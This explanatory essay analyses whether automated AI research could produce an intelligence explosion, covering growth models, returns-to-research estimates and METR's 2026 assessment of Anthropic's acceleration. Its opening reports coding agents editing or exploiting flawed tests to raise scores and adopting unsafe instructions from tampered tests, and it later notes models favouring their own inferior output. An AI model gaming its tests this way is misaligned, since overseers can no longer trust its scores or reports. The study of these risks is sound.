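The tests in particular should be protected because an agent that can edit them can raise its score without learning anything. Even when the tests are fixed, the score may not accurately measure progress toward the goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives a case in which this gap causes performance on the true objective to fall, although the system never changes its goals. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which tampered tests led coding agents to adopt unsafe instructions. Later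 versions kept these instructions even after the researchers switched to clean tests.

Access to the tests doesn't always lead to cheating. One of AIDE²'s scoring scripts failed on every case whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent fixed this with a patch. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited flaws in their tests fell from 55% to 32% during the run, though nobody had selected for that.

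A few systems now improve both their agents and the judges that evaluate them, but they check the judges against fixed reference answers. This works best where good references exist. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69% relied on goals that a machine can easily check, such as passing a test suite or matching a known answer. They also looked for working improvement loops in 22 subjects and found 55, but none in eight of the subjects. All but two of the loops used automatic tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a published result.

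AI research involves both quick tests and slow experiments. A program can check within minutes whether a routine runs faster. Learning whether a new training method works at full scale may require training a large model with it, and rewriting an AI agent's code doesn't shorten that experiment.

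## Do the gains from automated AI research outrun its rising difficulty?

When AI takes over AI research, each software improvement lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which helps produce the next improvement. But the next improvement also tends to be harder to find, because the easier discoveries tend to be made first. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this kind of process in 1995, and most recent calculations about an intelligence explosion start from it.

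### One equation, two exponents

The model describes how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ sets the overall speed. For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, so when A doubles, the same computers do twice as much useful work.

The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. Two teams often chase the same idea, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. If λ is 0.6, the pace rises by 52%. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given team can sustain falls by 29%.

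If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the curve dA/dt = kA^(1+p) again, with p = λ − β, so progress accelerates only if λ/β is above one. This ratio, usually called r, is the *returns to research*, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

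Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a month.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Third doubling complete after | 2.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Length of the next doubling after ten doublings | half a month | 2 months |
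| Doublings completed in the first year | 23 | 8 |

In the first case, software becomes about 8 million times as efficient within a year, and infinitely many doublings would occur within 15 months. In the second, it becomes 256 times as efficient within a year, and progress keeps slowing. But the two cases reach their third doubling less than two weeks apart, so an observer with slightly noisy data could not distinguish them at that point.

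Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a simpler example that measures progress in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run a second researcher on the same hardware. If each doubling of researchers takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the number of researchers goes to infinity after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

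Progress that "fizzles" in this sense can still be very fast, even without self-sustaining acceleration. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. In the first year, AI advances as much as it would in about five years at recent rates. It makes about a year and a half's worth of progress in the second year and one year's worth in the third.

### Measuring the returns

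Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, but the same exponents apply to human research. If effort and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an estimate of r. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
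| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, where estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates leave out some gains, such as new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so they guess that r for AI is between about 1 and 4.

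The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The image-recognition estimate measures research effort by counting paper authors. The figure for algorithms in general divides 28% annual growth in efficiency by 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and degrees, and Eth and Davidson warn against relying on it. Most importantly, researchers in these fields had more powerful computers every year, which may account for some of the past gains. In a software-only explosion, the hardware would stay the same.

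Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an estimate from image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models abler, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main round of training | 4 |
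| Remove the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the new algorithms that only larger hardware makes possible | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements that people will have used up before full automation | 1.2 |

The range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. The chain of adjustments is a sensible list of what could be wrong with the raw estimate, but the result depends heavily on individual guesses. The first adjustment doubles r, based on toy machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, and automated research would slow down.

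### How much progress would full automation compress?

Forethought's simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the total amount of thinking by 900. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to initially speed up by only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because the systems duplicate one another's work and have to wait for experiments. They hold hardware fixed and assume that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress. They also assume that software can improve by at most another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and that r falls steadily as software approaches that limit.

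The simulation estimates the chance that software progress alone would compress three or ten years of overall AI progress, at recent rates, into a short period. Three years is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The last column of the table gives the chance if software progress stayed at a constant pace after the initial speedup.

| Progress | Time taken | Full simulation | Constant pace after the initial speedup |
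|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The last column follows from Forethought's assumptions. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year requires a sixfold speedup. Forethought assumes an initial speedup between 2 and 32, with equal weight on each doubling, which implies a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold.

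Feedback hardly changes the one-year figures, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows. Those figures therefore depend almost entirely on how much the first fully automated researchers speed up research. Over four months, feedback makes a large difference, and ten years of progress in that time would be impossible without it, so the four-month figures are more relevant to whether there could be an explosion as opposed to a large speedup.

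The typical acceleration is also gentle. With Forethought's median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so software has to improve roughly a million-fold before the pace of progress doubles. This calculation ignores falling returns, which on the median guess start to slow progress after software has improved by a few factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden consider one more obstacle, the months it takes to train each new model. As research speeds up, training runs have to get shorter or they will hold up the research. In a variant of the simulation, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten runs instead of improving models, and the results barely change.

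These figures help clarify Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement over whether ten years of progress could happen in six months. Forethought estimates a 12% to 18% chance of that once AI has fully automated the research. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration would more likely than not follow automation, so he must expect higher returns, a bigger initial speedup or a more distant ceiling than Davidson and Houlden do.

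### Can extra thinking replace experiments?

If a company's AI researchers multiply a thousandfold and its computers don't, the researchers must share the same machines to test their ideas. The strength of this compute (computing power) objection depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

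| Increase in thinking | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can't do more than double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above one, λ must still exceed β. If σ equals one, as in Forethought's simulation, λ counts only in proportion to thinking's share of research. If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because even a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion.

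Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are easy to swap, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher, and they did. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, well within the range that permits an intelligence explosion.

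The second estimate, from the same data, is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

The estimates conflict because they measure computing power in different units. The first uses calculations, and the second uses experiments close to the size of the largest current models, on the theory that results from a small model may not hold for a big one. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a thousand times as many calculations. A full-sized experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on computing. Measured in calculations, this suggests that the two inputs are substitutes, because the company is buying more of what became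 cheaper. If the unit is experiments, the same spending suggests that computing is something the company apparently can't do without, since its share of the budget grows even as its price rises.

The data are too limited to show which unit is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. That is below the threshold of one, but too close to it to be sure.

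Eth and Davidson reply to the objection that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Better researchers waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas, and can switch to methods that need little computing, such as improving the tools and instructions around a finished model. They can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

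The last reply is the most important because, if it is right, researchers may not need full-sized experiments at all. But in Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small models doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they get a one-off thousandfold increase in the number they can run. To keep accelerating on fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that were an ever smaller fraction of the full size as the models improved. This is conceivable, but GPT-4 is evidence only for the one-off gain.

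The reply that more efficient software lets experiments use less computing power is weaker for a similar reason. If a company uses that efficiency to build more capable models on the same hardware, a full-sized experiment still takes as much of that hardware as before.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Two calculations from the autumn of 2026 use more recent data. Cunningham and colleagues find that an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% threshold. The first calculation derives that threshold from two estimates. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index, and r is about one, since software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. With r at one, research effort has to double whenever efficiency does, which requires a gain of roughly 15% for each of the 4.5 points.

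The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, had found no clear gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, not the required 100%.

This calculation is useful, but its conclusion is easily reversed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But if r were 1.8, well within Eth and Davidson's range, 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average, and if nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. The calculation also predates METR's November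 assessment of how much faster progress at Anthropic had become.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, questions measuring research effort with a single number. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

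An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly enough, which means the returns to each must be above one. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks using almost no resources, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks, and total effort stops growing.

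Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45. He starts from METR's *time horizon*, here the length of task that AI completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He credits a little under half of this progress to software and compares the result with the growth in laboratories' staff. His figure for the spread comes from only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he counts every task over an hour, the estimate drops to about 1.4, still above one.

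The efficiency returns, at 1.07, are the weak point. Tadepalli calculates them by averaging four estimates of software efficiency growth, with half the weight on the first, and dividing by staff growth of about 2.4 times a year. The last column shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give on its own.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
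| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Only those improvements that help models of every size | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

The bottom row differs from the others because most recorded gains in efficiency came from changes that mainly help very large models. In one analysis of progress from 2012 to 2023, such changes account for 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If AI software can improve only through such changes, progress on fixed hardware would soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers looked for improvements that suit large models because they expected to have larger computers every year.

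Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them ended in an explosion. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth exploded, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. His model includes computing power only for running AI researchers, so he reaches the 49% by assuming that they never run short of experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, most of those explosions would not happen. But he may also underestimate the chance of an explosion, because his model counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient at that task, when such an AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary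 researchers would.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 | Recent AI software, with human researchers and growing hardware |
| Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | The same, adjusted for full automation and fixed hardware |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none | Growth in efficiency over growth in all research inputs |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency only, over growth in staff |

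The estimates in the table are good evidence against being certain that r is above one or below it, but poor evidence for anything more exact, such as that r is slightly above one. They share much of their data, and the ranges from Forethought and Tadepalli both extend from well below one to well above it.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely without much stronger evidence for it. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris (2024) outlines in *Summary*, disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months.

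Thorstad's first objection is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by one leading estimate the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18.

The example shows diminishing returns, but it is weak evidence against an explosion. Because each researcher became an eighteenth as productive, keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort, or just over four doublings. Chips doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for hardware, between 5 and 7, although they suspect these are somewhat too high. With returns like that, progress would accelerate if the number of researchers grew as fast as the chips improved. In the discussion under Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI noted more generally that runaway growth is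 possible even with strong diminishing returns.

Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubt, that he had never called them decisive, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. This is a fair way to assign the burden of proof. Estimates of r are the right kind of answer, but they only partly meet his challenge because their central values are so close to one.

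He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains.

In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, too, each doubling of efficiency adds the same 4.5 points to the index. An explosion is still possible, because a fixed number of points might double research output each time. That depends on how much each point adds to research output, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

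Bottlenecks are his most serious objection. If AI progress needs several things at once, the slowest to improve limits overall progress. Suppose a training run divides its computing equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the computing the run needs. One reader replied that the inputs to AI are not separate bottlenecks, because a laboratory that is short of data can develop algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Another thought the same reasoning would wrongly rule out superhuman chess programs. Both replies assume that researchers can find a way around whatever is scarce, and Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers on whether that holds for experiments.

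Thorstad's remaining arguments concern two earlier defences of an explosion. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that a small advantage in ability over the average person enabled Alan Turing to design the computer. Thorstad objects that this example shows at most that the thesis holds at one point, while an explosion needs it to hold at every step. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and didn't design a computer. Bostrom had assumed that chips doubled every 18 months on constant research effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort was rising all the time.

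He is right on both counts, and his second point is why later estimates divide by the growth in effort. But for the thesis to hold, returns only need to stay above one until machines are far more capable than people. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the human level, since humans are presumably only the first animals clever enough to do science. Their argument is a reason to expect room for improvement, but it leaves open how hard each step would be.

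### What the equations leave out

None of these models can produce a discontinuity, because an equation for dA/dt gives ability a definite slope at every moment. Forethought says that it assumes smooth trends and probably underestimates the chance of extreme results in both directions. The one sudden event in its simulation is the start of full automation, when, on the median assumptions, software's doubling time drops at once from three months to eleven days. Ability grows faster from then on but doesn't jump, and after a week software is only seven weeks ahead of its old trend.

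Davidson and Houlden assume that sudden change of slope in their simulation, and in another variant they assume that the speedup builds up over five years. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so full automation never occurs. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this transition from AI that does nearly all of the research to AI that does all of it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts after the transition, and neither model calculates how long it would last.

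Even without a jump, an explosion could be very quick. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 3 possible. At that value, if the first doubling takes 30 days and duplicated effort is negligible, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and infinitely many would fit into less than three months. Physical limits would end the process at some point, but governments would have very little time to respond before then.

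A jump in ability would have to come from something the equations treat as fixed. An AI researcher might discover a way to build AI with hardly any experiments, as Eth and Davidson briefly imagine, and r could then rise from below one to well above it within weeks. Past growth rates provide no basis for estimating the probability of that. The models also can't show whether the gains would stay inside one company, since each has a single stock of technology and no rivals.

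Yudkowsky's complaint about Moore's Law also applies to r, since nearly all the estimates come from years when humans did the research. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the difference AI researchers would make in their first adjustment, where they double r to allow for more capable models. This adjustment is among the least certain steps in their calculation. Better estimates would have to come from inside the companies where AI already does part of the research.

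## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and already uses AI for part of its research, is probably improving its AI about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI itself probably accounts for most of the difference. This is the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

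A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

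METR estimates that AI progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in the past year as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

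The company has not fully automated its research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can use the public benchmark trend to argue about whether progress doubled, but they can't assess the 80% figure in the same way because METR's main reasons for it were redacted.

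Bot Mutiny also lists some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities work. The check would have been useful because a shift towards capabilities would speed up progress without any help from AI. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

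### What the index measures

The public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. A model whose ability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. From there, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve, so equal steps in ability might take it to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%.

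It also explains why the index gets less reliable as models improve. Once most scores are above 95%, a large gain in ability raises them by only a few points, and a few faulty questions can hide the increase. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this limit.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points. A steady rise in points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency, and if the number of points gained each year doubles, the growth rate has doubled too.

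| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 |
| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would weaken the main finding, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right. Some real acceleration seems very likely, but "twice as fast" is only the middle of a wide range.

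### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more.

1. An AI model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If training compute still grows at the old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For the total to rise from two units to four, software must now contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.
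2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing. Doubling the pace through labour alone then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the boost needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

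A tenfold boost in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many employees, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The arithmetic in the first step is correct, but the result is smaller if AI caused only part of the speedup. At METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so the AI-driven pace is about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Software would then need to improve a little over twice as fast, or only about 1.5 times as fast if the estimate for all developers is the better guide.

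The second step depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, but Whitfill and Wu could not determine its value. The table shows the labour boost needed for each software speedup if experimental computing stays on its previous trend. Cotra assumes σ = 1.

| Software improves | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 3 times | 2.3 times | 2.1 times |
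| 2 times as fast | Impossible | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 times as fast | Impossible | 9 times | 6.1 times |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can double the pace. If AI has doubled it by adding labour, σ must be higher than 0.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, including some that economists have endorsed. But a bottleneck could still appear at a higher speed, which Davidson always found more plausible. A speedup of 1.5 would not rule out even the strongest claims.

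The model of rising difficulty from the previous section provides a check on the third step. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, returns to research are one, and the pace doubled six months ago. Efficiency has then tripled in six months instead of rising 1.7-fold, so it is 1.7 times as high as the old trend implied. Research effort has to rise by another factor of 1.7 to maintain the doubled pace, which takes three times the labour on Cotra's square-root assumption. The original fourfold boost becomes twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure and to the boost reported by the staff.

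The same calculation gives an implausible result at the top of Cotra's range. If the pace had tripled six months ago, the labour boost would now have to be 81-fold, and nobody reports a boost near that size. So the software speedup is probably closer to twofold than threefold, or returns to research are above one, or progress became easier for reasons that have little to do with labour. Davidson points to reinforcement learning as one source of easier progress.

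Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess if METR's headline figure is right and AI caused nearly all of the change. The staff's self-reports add little support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

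Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

The code's value depends mainly on how much of research is coding. Suppose coding is half of research and combines with the other work in the same way that labour combines with experiments in Cotra's model. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The multiple falls to 2 if half of the code adds nothing, and to about 1.4 if three-quarters of it adds nothing.

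Some of the extra code probably does have little value. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The work was useful, but Anthropic lists it among jobs that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes evidently weren't worth an engineer's time before AI could make them quickly.

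So the code figures fit a twofold or threefold gain better than a tenfold one. They don't contradict Cotra's estimate for October, since Anthropic's models improved after June. But faster coding can't provide a tenfold gain on its own if even a tenth of a researcher's work stays as slow as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

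### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to be. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

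In the summer, there was already disagreement about how close the company was to this threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning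 threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 filing, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

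Expecting the pace to double is enough to meet the threshold, so the announcement is evidence of what Anthropic expects and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold on observed progress. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores can't establish whether the speedup was above or below two.

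### Work that is hard to check

METR's figures cover tasks with clear answers, and there is good evidence that AI does worse on other tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with nearly the same index score can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are to researchers.

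The models' weaknesses matter more here than their grades. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that chose its own improvements with this bias would choose inferior changes over better ones, which is one reason self-modifying agents depend heavily on automatic tests.

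The test doesn't refute METR's findings, because an assistant that falls short of an employee on every task can still save that employee most of a day's work. In Epoch AI's test, two Claude models also analysed a data centre at the level of a paid contractor. The test shows that people still have to supervise the models, which agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet do the most important parts of training on its own.

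The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't assume that automation will lead to superintelligence. They expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects the world. If the gap is growing, an index built from verifiable tasks could rise at twice its previous pace while the judgement needed to direct research improves much more slowly.

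Anthropic's own tests support both sides of this argument. The gains are large on well-defined work. The company regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run 4 times faster.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and asked models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but these results fall far short of showing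 that AI could direct the research.

Anthropic replies that AI could still speed up research a great deal even if humans set the direction. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. By its account, setting direction is perhaps a single-digit percentage of the work.

The reply is right about a speedup but not about an explosion. If direction-setting is 5% of the work and people always do it at their present speed, research labour can become at most 20 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, this would make software improve about 4.5 times as fast (the square root of 20), and overall progress about three times as fast as before October 2025. That gain would then fade as research became harder. Even a permanent human share of 5% would therefore prevent an explosion, so it matters a great deal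 whether AI learns to judge which research is worth doing.

### A jump, a steady speedup or a compounding one?

A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend, and a year at the top of METR's interval puts it less than two years ahead. Both are far short of the ten years' worth of progress that AI Impacts required for a jump.

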